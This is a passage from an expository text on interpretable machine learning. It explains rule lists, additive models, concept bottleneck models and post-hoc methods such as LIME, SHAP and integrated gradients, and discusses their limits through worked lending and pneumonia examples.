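2. Anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences: yes.
3. Anyone with more than three earlier offences: yes.
4. Everyone else: no.

For a man of 22 with two earlier offences, the first rule does not apply and the second predicts "yes". A judge can also see that the list, oddly, predicts "yes" for a woman of 22 with three earlier offences but "no" for a woman of 20 with the same record. The judge might decide this difference is an accident of the data and give the prediction less weight.

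The program that found this list, CORELS, starts with an empty list and tries adding rules. Its main shortcut works because later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones, since a case leaves the list at the first rule that applies to it. Suppose that C is 0.01 and that the first three rules already misclassify 20 per cent of all cases. Every list that begins with these rules must have a total penalty of at least 0.20 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.23. If the program has already found a complete list with a penalty of 0.22, it can skip every list that begins with those three rules. On datasets with thousands of cases and hundreds of candidate rules, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and took about ten minutes to prove that no better one existed.

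The proof applies only to the given candidate rules, training data and value of C. Angelino and colleagues also warn that their lists predict outcomes but do not identify causes, so officials should not use them to design policy.

Long rule lists are harder to read than they look, because each rule applies only to people who match none of the rules before it. In the list above, the order of the first three rules makes no difference, since they all predict "yes". But when a list mixes "yes" and "no", a reader who skips to the rule that seems to fit may get the wrong answer.

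### Additive models

Trees and rule lists divide numerical inputs at a few sharp boundaries, so a person's predicted risk may jump on a birthday. An additive model gives each input a curve instead. To make a prediction, the reader reads each input's contribution off its curve, adds the contributions to a starting value, and converts the sum into a probability.

Additive models of risk usually sum their terms on the log-odds scale, which keeps every predicted risk between 0 and 1. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and a risk of 0.10 has log-odds of −2.20.

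Such a model cannot match all four cells of the lender's table, whatever contributions it gives the two warning signs. An applicant with neither sign starts at −2.20. To match the table, high debt alone has to add 0.81, which gives a risk of 0.20, and a late payment alone has to add 1.35, which gives 0.30. An applicant with both signs then gets −2.20 + 0.81 + 1.35 = −0.04, a risk of 0.49, whereas the true model gives 0.60. A lender that refuses everyone above 0.50 would therefore accept these applicants, though it would reject them under the true model. A training program would spread the error over all four cells.

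Adding a pairwise term of about 0.44, which applies only to people with both warning signs, fixes the model. The reader then has a third plot to read, and the debt plot alone no longer shows debt's full effect on the prediction. This is little extra work with two inputs, but a model with 46 inputs has 1,035 possible pairs.

The most widely used additive models of this kind are explainable boosting machines. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, set out the training loop:

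1. The program divides each numerical input, such as income, into ranges that contain roughly equal numbers of past cases. It gives every range a score of zero.
2. It grows a small decision tree to predict the errors that the model still makes. The tree may ask only about the first input.
3. It multiplies the tree's predictions by a small number, such as 0.01, and adds the results to the scores of the matching ranges.
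4. It recalculates the errors and repeats steps 2 and 3 for the next input.
5. After the last input it returns to the first, and it continues for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Suppose that borrowers with a late payment default 20 percentage points more often than the model predicts, and that no other input can account for this. In the simplest version, which adds up probabilities directly, each round closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap. About 7 points remain after 100 rounds and 1 point after 300. The program may grow thousands of trees, but a reader needs only the final list of scores for each input. The program can then search the remaining errors for the most useful pairs of inputs and add a grid of scores for each pair.

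The finished curves look more certain than they are. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ask how much a curve would change if engineers collected new data and retrained the model. The usual way to find out is to retrain it many times on random samples of the data, which takes a lot of computing. Fang and colleagues change the training loop so that the model averages its trees instead of adding them up, which lets them calculate a margin of error for every curve directly. These margins help a reader judge whether a bump is likely to be real before she spends time looking for its cause.

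### How a readable model exposed the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, American researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But another program learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die.

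In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, recalls asking the doctors about this at the next project meeting. They considered asthma a serious danger for such patients, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

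The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma variable. They still rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong with them. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight and change it.

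Twenty years later Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained an additive model on records of 14,199 of these patients. It had 56 terms, ten of them pairwise. The model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also have received earlier or more intensive care.

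Engineers can repair such a term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it does not shift the average prediction, because the program sets every term to average zero over the training patients. But the model then treats asthmatics as if asthma made no difference, which doctors believe is wrong. To redraw the term, the engineers have to decide how much risk asthma should add, and they cannot learn from the records how many asthmatics would have died without intensive care. They would have to ask doctors or find other data.

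Whether the model needs repair depends on its purpose. In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the original model is right for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. Only someone who wants to change that care has to correct the model. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because asthmatics there did die less often.

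The doctors could find these patterns because they could look through all 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Looking at every term for one minute would take about 70 hours. They instead examined three patients and showed the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. These explanations are accurate, unlike many explanations of black boxes, because they use the numbers that the model actually adds. But the thousands of terms that nobody has read could easily include another rule like the one about asthma.

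### When the inputs mislead the reader

Readers can follow every step of a simple model and still draw false conclusions from it, because its inputs may overlap or may not mean what their names suggest. In Lipton's flu model, for example, vaccination and age overlap, so the weight on vaccination can change sign when age is added as an input.

Suppose a lender records late payments and letters from debt collectors, and nearly every applicant has both or neither. One scoring model gives two points for each, and another gives four points for a late payment and none for a letter. The models give almost every applicant the same score, so the data provide little reason to prefer either. But someone who reads only the second model will conclude that letters from debt collectors do not matter.

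The training loop of the explainable boosting machine partly addresses this. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, say that it takes small steps and visits the inputs in turn to reduce the effects of overlap between inputs. If two inputs carry the same information, each gets about half of the credit. With large steps, the first would get nearly all of it, and the second would look irrelevant only because it came later. However, splitting the credit means that each curve shows only about half of the combined effect, so a reader who looks at one curve will underestimate that effect.

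Overlap also makes repairs less reliable. Wheezing is another input in the pneumonia model, and many asthmatics wheeze. If engineers remove asthma and retrain the model, the wheezing term may take over part of the false benefit. Editing the asthma term without retraining avoids this, though the wheezing term may already include some of the benefit.

Obscure inputs cause a different problem. In the pneumonia data, 91 per cent of patients have a recorded heart rate of zero, which means nobody measured it or somebody assumed it was normal. The data contain no heart rates between 40 and 120, so the number a doctor reads off the curve for a normal rate of 80 is not based on any patient's record. Caruana and colleagues would print a chart beside every curve showing how many patients have each value, which would make the gap obvious.

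Readers may still explain away what they see. In *We Need a Human-Centered Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan describes interviews in which data scientists examined models of income trained on flawed data. One noticed on an additive model's plots that being exactly 38 seemed to raise income the most, and was not sure why, but said, "I guess if that's what's shown… makes sense."

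The usual defence of simple models is that a black box trained on the same data has the same faults, only hidden. Caruana and colleagues discovered how the hospitals had coded heart rates because the curve looked strange, and a neural network would have given them no curve. This defence works for an engineer who wants to know what her model does, but not for someone who wants to know what would happen if a patient's heart rate or a borrower's debt changed. A prediction model cannot show this, however easy it is to read. People are less likely to read it as if it could when its inputs are ones that specialists understand and none merely repeats another. RiskSLIM lets users set such limits directly, for example by allowing a score to include "male" or "female" but not both.

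### Concept bottleneck models

The models described so far all need inputs that mean something individually, such as age or debt. An image consists of pixels, and Rudin and colleagues doubt that anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few of them. A concept bottleneck model therefore first translates the image into named concepts. Koh and colleagues popularised the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), with examples including X-rays of arthritic knees. A neural network scores each concept in the X-ray, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space". A second, simpler model uses only these scores to estimate how severe the arthritis is.

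To train the network, engineers need images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the final answer. They can train the two stages separately or together. A doctor then sees a short list of concepts with their scores, and can work through the second stage by hand if it is a linear model or a small tree. If the network has missed a bone spur that she can see, she can correct the score and get a new estimate. However, she cannot see how the network arrived at the scores.

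The concept scores may also contain more information than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model that identifies birds gives "red wings" a score of 0.93 for one species and 0.90 for another. A reader would interpret both scores as "yes, red wings", but the second stage can use the small difference to separate the species. That difference may come from the shape of the beak or even the background of the photographs, so the reader would be wrong to believe that wing colour decided the matter. If she corrected both scores to 1, the model could no longer tell the two species apart.

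Training the two stages together encourages leakage, because the network gets better results when the scores carry useful information beyond the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that this can happen even when the stages are trained separately and the network learns only to predict the concepts. Engineers can round each score to "yes" or "no" to remove the small differences that carry the extra information, but the model may then become less accurate if the list of concepts is incomplete. Some designs therefore add a separate channel for everything that the concepts leave out. This keeps the extra information apart from the concept scores, but no named concept explains that part of the decision.

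By 2025 researchers had better ways to measure leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, by Parisini and colleagues, proposed one measure for information about the final answer that leaks into the concept scores and another for information that leaks from one concept into another. These measures predicted how well a model would respond when people corrected its concepts, which matters most to a doctor who wants to overrule the model.

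Sun and colleagues also extended the approach to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). Their models classify text through named concepts, such as praise for the acting in a film review. A language model proposes the concepts and another program labels the training texts, so nobody has to label thousands of reviews by hand. But the concept names are only as reliable as the automatic labels, which someone has to check. Sun and colleagues also built a version that writes text. Since no list of concepts covers everything a sentence needs, this version also has an unnamed channel, trained to carry as little information as possible about the named concepts.

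In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model of eight billion parameters with a built-in layer of concepts. Its developers chose some of the concepts in advance, and the model learned others during training, which somebody must name afterwards. Concept models of this size have the same difficulty as the hospital's 4,000 terms. A reader can look at the few concepts that contributed most to a particular word, but there are too many to check them all for the one that is wrong.

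## Explaining a model that cannot be read directly

People can still run a model that is too complex to read. Most post-hoc methods run it many times on altered inputs and summarise how the output changes. They differ in which inputs they alter and how they summarise the results, so two methods can give different numbers for the same prediction even when both are applied correctly. These methods take computing time, which depends mainly on the number of runs, and the user also needs time to work out what the summary means.

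### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which shows which parts of an input mattered for one prediction. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random, and runs the model on each copy.
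3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is more like the original.
4. It picks a few parts and fits a linear model that predicts the black box's output from whether each part is present.

The linear model is the one that minimises this sum over all copies:

weight of the copy × (black box's output − linear model's output)²

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method, LIME, with 5,000 altered copies of each input. On a laptop, it took less than 3 seconds to explain a prediction by 1,000 combined decision trees, and about 10 minutes to explain one by a large image network. The reader gets a short list of parts of the input, with a number for each. In one test, they used LIME on a program that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The program sorted 94 per cent of new messages correctly, but LIME's lists included words such as "Posting" and "Host",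 which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. A reader could spot this fault in seconds from the lists, but not from the accuracy figure.

The user has to choose how quickly the weights fall as copies become less like the original, and this choice can change the explanation. The lender's applicant with both warning signs has a risk of 0.60. Keeping or removing each sign gives four combinations. If all four count equally, the best linear model starts at 0.05 and adds 0.30 for the late payment and 0.20 for the debt, which makes her risk 0.55. If the weights fall very steeply, it adds 0.40 and 0.30 instead. It then matches the lender's model for her and for anyone who differs from her by one sign, but it gives an applicant with neither sign a risk of −0.10, which is impossible.

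LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can produce different lists. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. Users can repeat the run with more copies and see which parts stay on the list. They can also measure how well the linear model fits the copies, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, because no linear model will be faithful if the black box is highly nonlinear near the input.

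### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the input variables. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they are used to share a team's earnings among its members. The calculation starts at the baseline and switches the inputs one at a time to their values in the case being explained, recording how much the output changes at each step. Since an input's effect can depend on which inputs were switched before it, the calculation averages each input's change over every possible order.

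For the applicant with both warning signs, let the baseline be an applicant with neither, whose risk is 0.10. There are two orders:

| Order | Late payment adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Late payment first** | 0.20 (from 0.10 to 0.30) | 0.30 (from 0.30 to 0.60) |
| **High debt first** | 0.40 (from 0.20 to 0.60) | 0.10 (from 0.10 to 0.20) |
| **Average** | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The late payment gets 0.30 and the debt gets 0.20. Together with the baseline of 0.10, they add up to 0.60.

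For a model with M inputs, the formula for the attribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the output when only those inputs have the applicant's values. The sum covers every possible S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

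Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as the sum of a baseline and an attribution for each input, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The sum must equal the prediction, and an absent input must get an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its attribution must not fall.

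An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million combinations. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP saves time by running the model on a sample of combinations and fitting a linear model, as LIME does. Its weights differ from LIME's and force the linear model to match both the baseline and the prediction exactly. In the lender's case, the linear model starts at 0.10 and adds 0.30 and 0.20 to reach 0.60. Kernel SHAP's results can also vary between runs because it uses a sample.

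The reader needs to know the baseline to use the numbers. SHAP usually compares a case with the average of many past cases. If the four kinds of applicant were equally common, the average risk would be 0.30, and the same applicant's attributions would be 0.175 for the late payment and 0.125 for the debt. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that the rule for filling in missing inputs also substantially affects the attributions.

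### Why subtracting an attribution gives the wrong answer

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her debt accounts for 0.20 of her risk of 0.60. She may expect a risk of 0.40 once she has paid off the debt, but the model would give her 0.30. The attribution is correct, but she is wrong to read it as the amount by which her risk would fall. The 0.20 is the average of the 0.30 that debt adds for someone with a late payment and the 0.10 that it adds for someone without one. She has a late payment, so only the 0.30 applies to her. If the lender accepted risks of up to 0.35, she might give up on a loan that she could get by paying off the debt.

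To find out what would happen without the debt, someone only has to change that input and run the model again. People often have a harder question, which is what they would need to change to get a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answering it with an example of a changed input that leads to another outcome. A program searches for

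the input x′ that is closest to x and gives the output the person wants

If the lender refuses everyone with a risk above 0.25, removing the late payment from this applicant's input would lower the risk to 0.20, below the cutoff.

Wachter and colleagues say such explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it and get a different one in future. This example would help her contest the refusal if the late payment was an error in her record. Otherwise, she can only wait until the payment is no longer recent. Engineers therefore have to specify which inputs people can change. They also have to define "closest", for example by deciding whether paying off €5,000 of debt is a smaller change than earning €200 more a month.

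The search may run the model many times, but checking the answer takes only one run. The reader still has to judge whether the change is realistic. If an applicant pays off her debt with savings, and the model also takes savings as an input, her real application will differ from the one in the explanation.

### Attribution for neural networks

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, too many to try in different combinations. With a neural network, a computer can instead calculate the gradient for all inputs at once. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input increases slightly.

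The gradient alone can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input is responsible for the entire output. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way:

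attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for input i between x′ and x

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

Like Shapley values, the attributions should add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline's output. If they don't, the user needs to take more steps along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues usually got within 5 per cent of that difference by calculating the gradient 20 to 300 times. The program then highlights the parts of the picture or sentence with the largest attributions. In a network that predicts how molecules behave, the researchers noticed that several atoms had identical attributions despite having different neighbours, and traced this to an error in the network's design.

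Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two limits, €10,000 based on income and €30,000 based on collateral, and the baseline for both is zero. Shapley values assign €5,000 to each input, because the offer rises only when the second limit is added, and each limit comes second in half of the possible orderings. Integrated gradients assign all €10,000 to income, because the income limit is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual limits. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

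They had also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others found counterexamples, and proves uniqueness under four revised sets of conditions. Such a proof is useful to someone who already wants those conditions, but it does not establish that they suit the question being asked. For example, the usual baseline for images is a black picture. A black pixel is then the same in the input x and the baseline x′, so it gets an attribution of zero even if the network recognised a black cat by its colour.

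### Describing the whole model

An auditor usually wants to know how a model treats people in general. A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes with one input. To draw it, a program gives every past case the same value v for that input, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the outputs. It then repeats this for other values:

height of the plot at v = average of f(v, the case's other inputs) over all past cases

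If the lender's four kinds of applicant are equally common, the plot for debt rises from 0.20 to 0.40. High debt adds 0.10 to the risk of half the applicants and 0.30 to the risk of the other half, but a reader might conclude from the plot that it adds 0.20 to everyone's. Drawing a separate line for each group would show the difference.

Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on an input. A program shuffles that input's values among the past cases, so that one person has another's debt, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

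importance = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

This takes one run of the model per case for each shuffle. The result describes a single model, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, warn that an input can be important for one accurate model and unimportant for another. They recommend calculating the range of importance over the Rashomon set. In the earlier example of two scoring models, late payments and letters from debt collectors nearly always occur together. Shuffling the letters changes nothing in the model that gives them no points, but makes the model that gives them two points less accurate. If the range starts at zero, the auditor can conclude that a lender could do without the letters, but to learn whether the model in use relies on them, she needs the importance calculated for that model.

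A third approach is to train a small decision tree to imitate the black box. Standard tree-growing algorithms run short of training examples in the deeper branches. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) solve this by creating new inputs wherever the tree needs them and labeling them with the black box's outputs. In their tests, the trees were substantially more accurate than those of several other methods, and at least as easy to understand in a user study. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), they also prove that with enough new inputs, the tree approaches the one a greedy algorithm would grow from unlimited data.

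That tree may still be a poor copy, because a small tree can't represent everything a large model does. Besides reading the tree, the reader has to find out how often, and for whom, it disagrees with the model. The errors may all fall on one group, as with the lender's summary that was right for 95 per cent of applicants.

### Inputs that never occur

Many of these methods create inputs that could not describe a real person. To draw a partial dependence plot for age, a program may run the model on a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years. The training data contained nobody like this, so the model's output may not be sensible, but the plot still averages it in with the rest. Permutation importance, LIME and the usual version of SHAP can also create impossible combinations.

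In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) tested partial dependence plots on 200 made-up cases in which two inputs were nearly equal. He trained a decision tree on an outcome whose true formula he knew. The plots were far from the true effects, because the calculation also used combinations of the two inputs that were far from any of the data. He then trained neural networks on 50 similar datasets, and many of the plots were too inaccurate to be useful.

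Averaging only the real cases near each value avoids the impossible people but creates another problem. Older people have usually worked for longer, so the plot for age would also include the effect of experience. Apley's solution, accumulated local effects, uses small changes to real cases. For people between 40 and 45, a program calculates the output as if each were 45, subtracts the output as if each were 40, and averages the differences. Everything else about each person stays the same, so experience cancels out. The program does this for every age range and adds up the results:

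height of the plot at v = sum, over all ranges up to v, of the average of [f(top of range, other inputs) − f(bottom of range, other inputs)]

It then shifts the whole curve up or down so that its average is zero. In Apley's tests, these plots stayed close to the true effects. They also need only two model runs per case, however many points the plot has, whereas a partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 50 runs per case. The method still needs enough real cases in each range, and like partial dependence it can hide differences between groups.

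Shuffling has the same fault, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that avoiding it requires training at least one more model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three repairs. One replaces an input's values only with values that are plausible given the person's other inputs. Another uses "knockoffs", artificial copies of the inputs that keep the correlations between them. The third builds on accumulated local effects. The paper reports that these repairs reduce or eliminate the problem. But restricted shuffling changes what is measured to how much an input adds to the others. If two inputs are near duplicates, both may appear unimportant, although the model would fail without the pair.

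SHAP users face a similar choice between two ways of filling in missing inputs. In theory, Lundberg and Lee use values that fit the known inputs. These are hard to calculate, and *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) notes that the SHAP software by default treats the inputs as if they were independent, which creates combinations of inputs that no real person could have. The theoretical version avoids this, but it can give credit to an input that the model ignores. If most people with letters from debt collectors also have late payments, learning about a letter raises the expected risk, and the letter gets part of the credit even if its weight in the model is zero. The default is better for an engineer who wants to know what the model uses, but its numbers are less trustworthy when inputs are strongly correlated.

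*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The two scoring models show why, since retraining on nearly the same data could produce either one. If a ranking is faithful to each model, letters may be near the top one month and at the bottom the next. If the ranking stays the same, it is wrong for at least one of the models. Avoiding both problems requires leaving the two inputs unranked. The paper proposes averaging the attributions over many retrained models, which gives interchangeable inputs equal shares. These averages suit a reader who wants to learn about the data, but an engineer who has to fix one model needs that model's own attributions.

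Another fix is to treat correlated inputs as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and that attributions for whole groups can succeed. A lender could report one number for "payment problems", covering both late payments and letters. The reader learns less but has no reason to wonder how the model split the weight between the two.

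### When methods disagree

Most data scientists who use these methods run more than one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 of them, and 21 said the methods often disagreed about the same prediction. They objected when methods listed different top inputs, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether an input had raised or lowered the output. They weren't bothered by differences in the numbers themselves, which 24 of the 25 considered impossible to compare.

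The researchers then compared six methods on several models and datasets. They scored how similarly each pair of methods ranked the inputs, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. For a neural network with only seven inputs, trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs scored below zero for multiple defendants. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a score of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, scored 0.001 on individual pixels.

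Defenders of the methods reply that some of this disagreement is only apparent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods which disagree are often calculating different quantities, and offers a checklist for reporting which one a method calculates. Suppose a model's output is 3 × A + B, and a case has A = 1 and B = 5. The gradient ranks A first, because increasing A by one changes the output more than increasing B by one. Gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the input's value, ranks B first, because B contributes 5 of the total of 8. Each ranking is correct for the quantity being calculated. This fits what Krishna and colleagues found on the COMPAS data, where the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

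The reply explains the numbers but does not help users who don't know which quantity they need. Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86 per cent of the answers, people either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods that satisfy the usual mathematical conditions tend to produce similar attributions. Comparing two such methods can reveal programming errors, but it doesn't test the assumptions they share, so their agreement doesn't prove that the attributions are correct.

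*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to how they treat inputs that reinforce each other and inputs that are correlated. It divides the cases into regions where these effects are small, so that the methods agree within each region. In the lender's model, two regions are enough to remove the disagreement completely. Debt adds 0.30 to the risk for applicants with a late payment and 0.10 for the others, which gives the reader the correct answer to the applicant's question about paying off her debt. If a model has many inputs, the reader may have to read many regions.

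*XALIGN* (2026) likewise treats disagreement between explanations as information about the model, and argues for visual tools that help people investigate such disagreement. An engineer who sees LIME and SHAP give different results for debt could check whether debt's effect depends on another input.

Explanations can also change when the predictions do not. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that give the same predictions and finds that their attributions depend on the kind of model. A bank that replaces one model with another can't assume that its old explanations still apply, even if both models would give each past applicant the same decision.

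### Saliency maps that ignore the model

People tend to trust a saliency map if it highlights the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely.

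Maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using a trained model. Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM did change, as they should. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the pixel scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, soon became unrelated to those in the original map, but a person could still see the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers. This is partly because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the image stays visible in the map whatever the network does.

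In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images and did no better than chance on new ones. Several methods still produced maps that a person could mistake for sensible explanations. For example, guided backpropagation marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, good and bad networks may both respond to that object, and their maps will look alike. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that guided backpropagation passes a revised test that uses images combining several objects or parts of objects. This weakens the claim that these methods never depend on the model. Their maps are still unsafe to use for debugging,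 because someone looking at an ordinary photograph can't tell whether the map reflects the network or only the photograph. Engineers can run the randomisation test on their own network and images before relying on a method. A map that passes depends on the network but may still describe it incorrectly.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that, for complex models, this can be no better than random guessing. The theorem covers every complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate contributions from each input, an input's attribution depends only on its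 own contribution.

Suppose a model predicts an applicant's risk from her income alone. She earns €50,000, her predicted risk is 0.30 and the average risk is 0.20. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between these risks, so income, the only input, gets 0.10. The attribution is the same whether risk rises or falls with income at €50,000, so she can't use it to work out whether earning slightly more would lower her predicted risk.

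In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues extend this idea by constructing a model that combines any given attribution with any given behaviour near the applicant. They leave the model unchanged near the applicant and alter it elsewhere until it produces the chosen attribution. So no rule for inferring the behaviour near the applicant from the attribution works for all models. A rule that detects 80 per cent of the models in which the risk rises cannot be guaranteed to identify more than 20 per cent of those in which it falls. Someone who ignored the model and answered "rises" at random 80 per cent of the time would do equally well.

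The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The input can vary smoothly around the case in question. The researchers say that the proof also works for inputs with enough separate values, but it does not cover yes-or-no inputs like the lender's.
- The baseline includes at least some cases outside the small range that the reader is asking about.
- The model could have almost any shape. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and attributions describe linear models correctly.

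The theorem concerns the worst model that could exist, so attribution methods might still work in practice if training rarely produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in nearly every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the case being explained. On images, every method was close to guessing.

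This is strong evidence against using SHAP to decide what an applicant should change. SHAP's numbers still correctly divide the difference between a prediction and its baseline, which is useful to someone who wants to know why one applicant's score is above average. But Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on survival. That conclusion does not follow, because an input's attribution can be zero even when changing the input would alter the output.

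One remedy is to decide exactly what the question is and then run the model until the answer is clear. Suppose an engineer suspects that a network reacts to a ten-pixel watermark on X-rays. If she knows a limit on how sharply the network's output can change, she could detect a real reaction more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms, by running the network about 20,000 times. This may take her less work than interpreting an attribution, since the computer does the checking and she reads only the result. She can't test everything this way, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs she wants to vary together.

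### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Method | Computing cost | What the reader has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the output be if this input were different? | Change the input and run the model again | One run | Whether the changed input is realistic |
| What would lead to a different decision? | Counterfactual explanation | A search, then one run to check the answer | Whether the person can make the change |
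| Which words or patches mattered near this input? | LIME | Thousands of runs per prediction | How well the linear model fits, and whether repeated runs agree |
| Why does this prediction differ from a baseline? | Shapley values | Every combination of inputs, or a sample | What the baseline is, and whether inputs are correlated |
| The same question for a neural network with many inputs | Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Whether the baseline makes sense, and whether the attributions add up |
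| How does the average output change with one input? | Accumulated local effects, or partial dependence if the inputs are unrelated | Two runs per case, or one per case for each point on the plot | Whether the effect differs between groups |
| How much does accuracy depend on one input? | Permutation importance, with restricted shuffling if inputs are correlated | One run per case for each shuffle | Whether other accurate models rely on the same input |
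| What rules does the model roughly follow? | Imitation tree | One run for each new input | Where the tree and the model disagree |

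## Reading the inside of a neural network

Most of the methods described so far compare a network's outputs with its inputs and leave out what happens in between. An engineer with access to the network can also record its activations and try to work out what they represent, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. This can help with questions that altering the inputs may not settle, such as whether a model worked out its answer in steps or had memorised it, but each answer has so far taken a lot of human work.

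### Neurons, layers and activations

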